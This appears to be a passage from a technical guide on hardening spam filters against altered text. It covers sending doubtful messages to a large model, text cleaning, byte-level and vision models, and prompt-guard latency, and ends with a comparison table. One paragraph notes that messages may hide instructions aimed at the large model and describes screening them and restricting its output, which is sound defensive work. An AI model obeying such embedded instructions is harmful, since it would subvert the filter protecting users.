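The benefit depends on which messages go to the large model. If the selection rule picks out 80% of the altered spam that the small filter would have missed, and the large model recognises 90% of those messages, the system catches 72% of the spam that the small filter would have missed. A rule based only on the small filter's uncertainty would skip messages that the filter misclassifies with high confidence. Unusual characters, a large difference between the scores for the original and cleaned text,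 and many words missing from a dictionary are better reasons to send a message to the large model.

The large model should receive the original text and the cleaned copy, with a screenshot if the message has unusual formatting. A message can also contain instructions aimed at the model, like the hidden one in the web pages that Sans AI produces. A classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 can screen for these, and the large model should only be able to return a label from a fixed list.

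The large model needs the same tests as the small filter, including a count of false positives, because it may correctly read "r3fund" in a real customer's message and then treat the odd spelling as a sign of fraud.

### Choosing by threat, delay and language

For an existing filter, the cheapest plan is to clean the text, add altered copies to the training data, and send doubtful messages to a larger model. A developer who is already choosing a new model could consider one that reads bytes. A model that reads screenshots makes sense only if layout or styling affects what the messages mean to a reader.

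A faster version of a model can be weaker in some languages. On a data-centre graphics chip, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, and the 22-million-parameter version takes 19.3. The smaller version is based on an English model, and its detection performance falls further behind the larger version's in other languages. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, suggests the smaller version for those who have limited computing power and need only English.

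| Main threat | Option to try first | Added delay per message | Language coverage | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes and invisible characters | Cleaning | Very little | Needs separate rules for some languages | Typing errors, layout |
| Known misspellings and substitutions | Training on altered copies | None | Languages in the training examples | New kinds of alteration |
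| Familiar words in unusual tokens | Training on varied tokenisations | None | Languages in the training examples | Most changes to the letters themselves |
| Extra spaces and fragmented words | A modified tokeniser, after a separate test | Probably little | Depends on the vocabulary and the model | Look-alikes, layout |
| Changed capitals, dropped or repeated letters | A byte-level model | Depends on how it groups bytes | Can represent any language, but needs examples to learn from | Look-alikes, Unicode styling, layout |
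| Highlighting, columns, letters drawn from symbols | A vision-language model with a screenshot | Time to draw and process the image | Needs suitable fonts and training | Stripes, faint letters, some scrambled words |
| Styled characters in an image, where layout doesn't matter | OCR followed by a text classifier | Time for the screenshot and OCR | Depends on the OCR program | Highlighting, misspellings |
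| Unfamiliar or combined alterations | A large model as a second reader | Often seconds, for selected messages only | Usually broad, but needs a test in each language | Messages that the selection rule misses |
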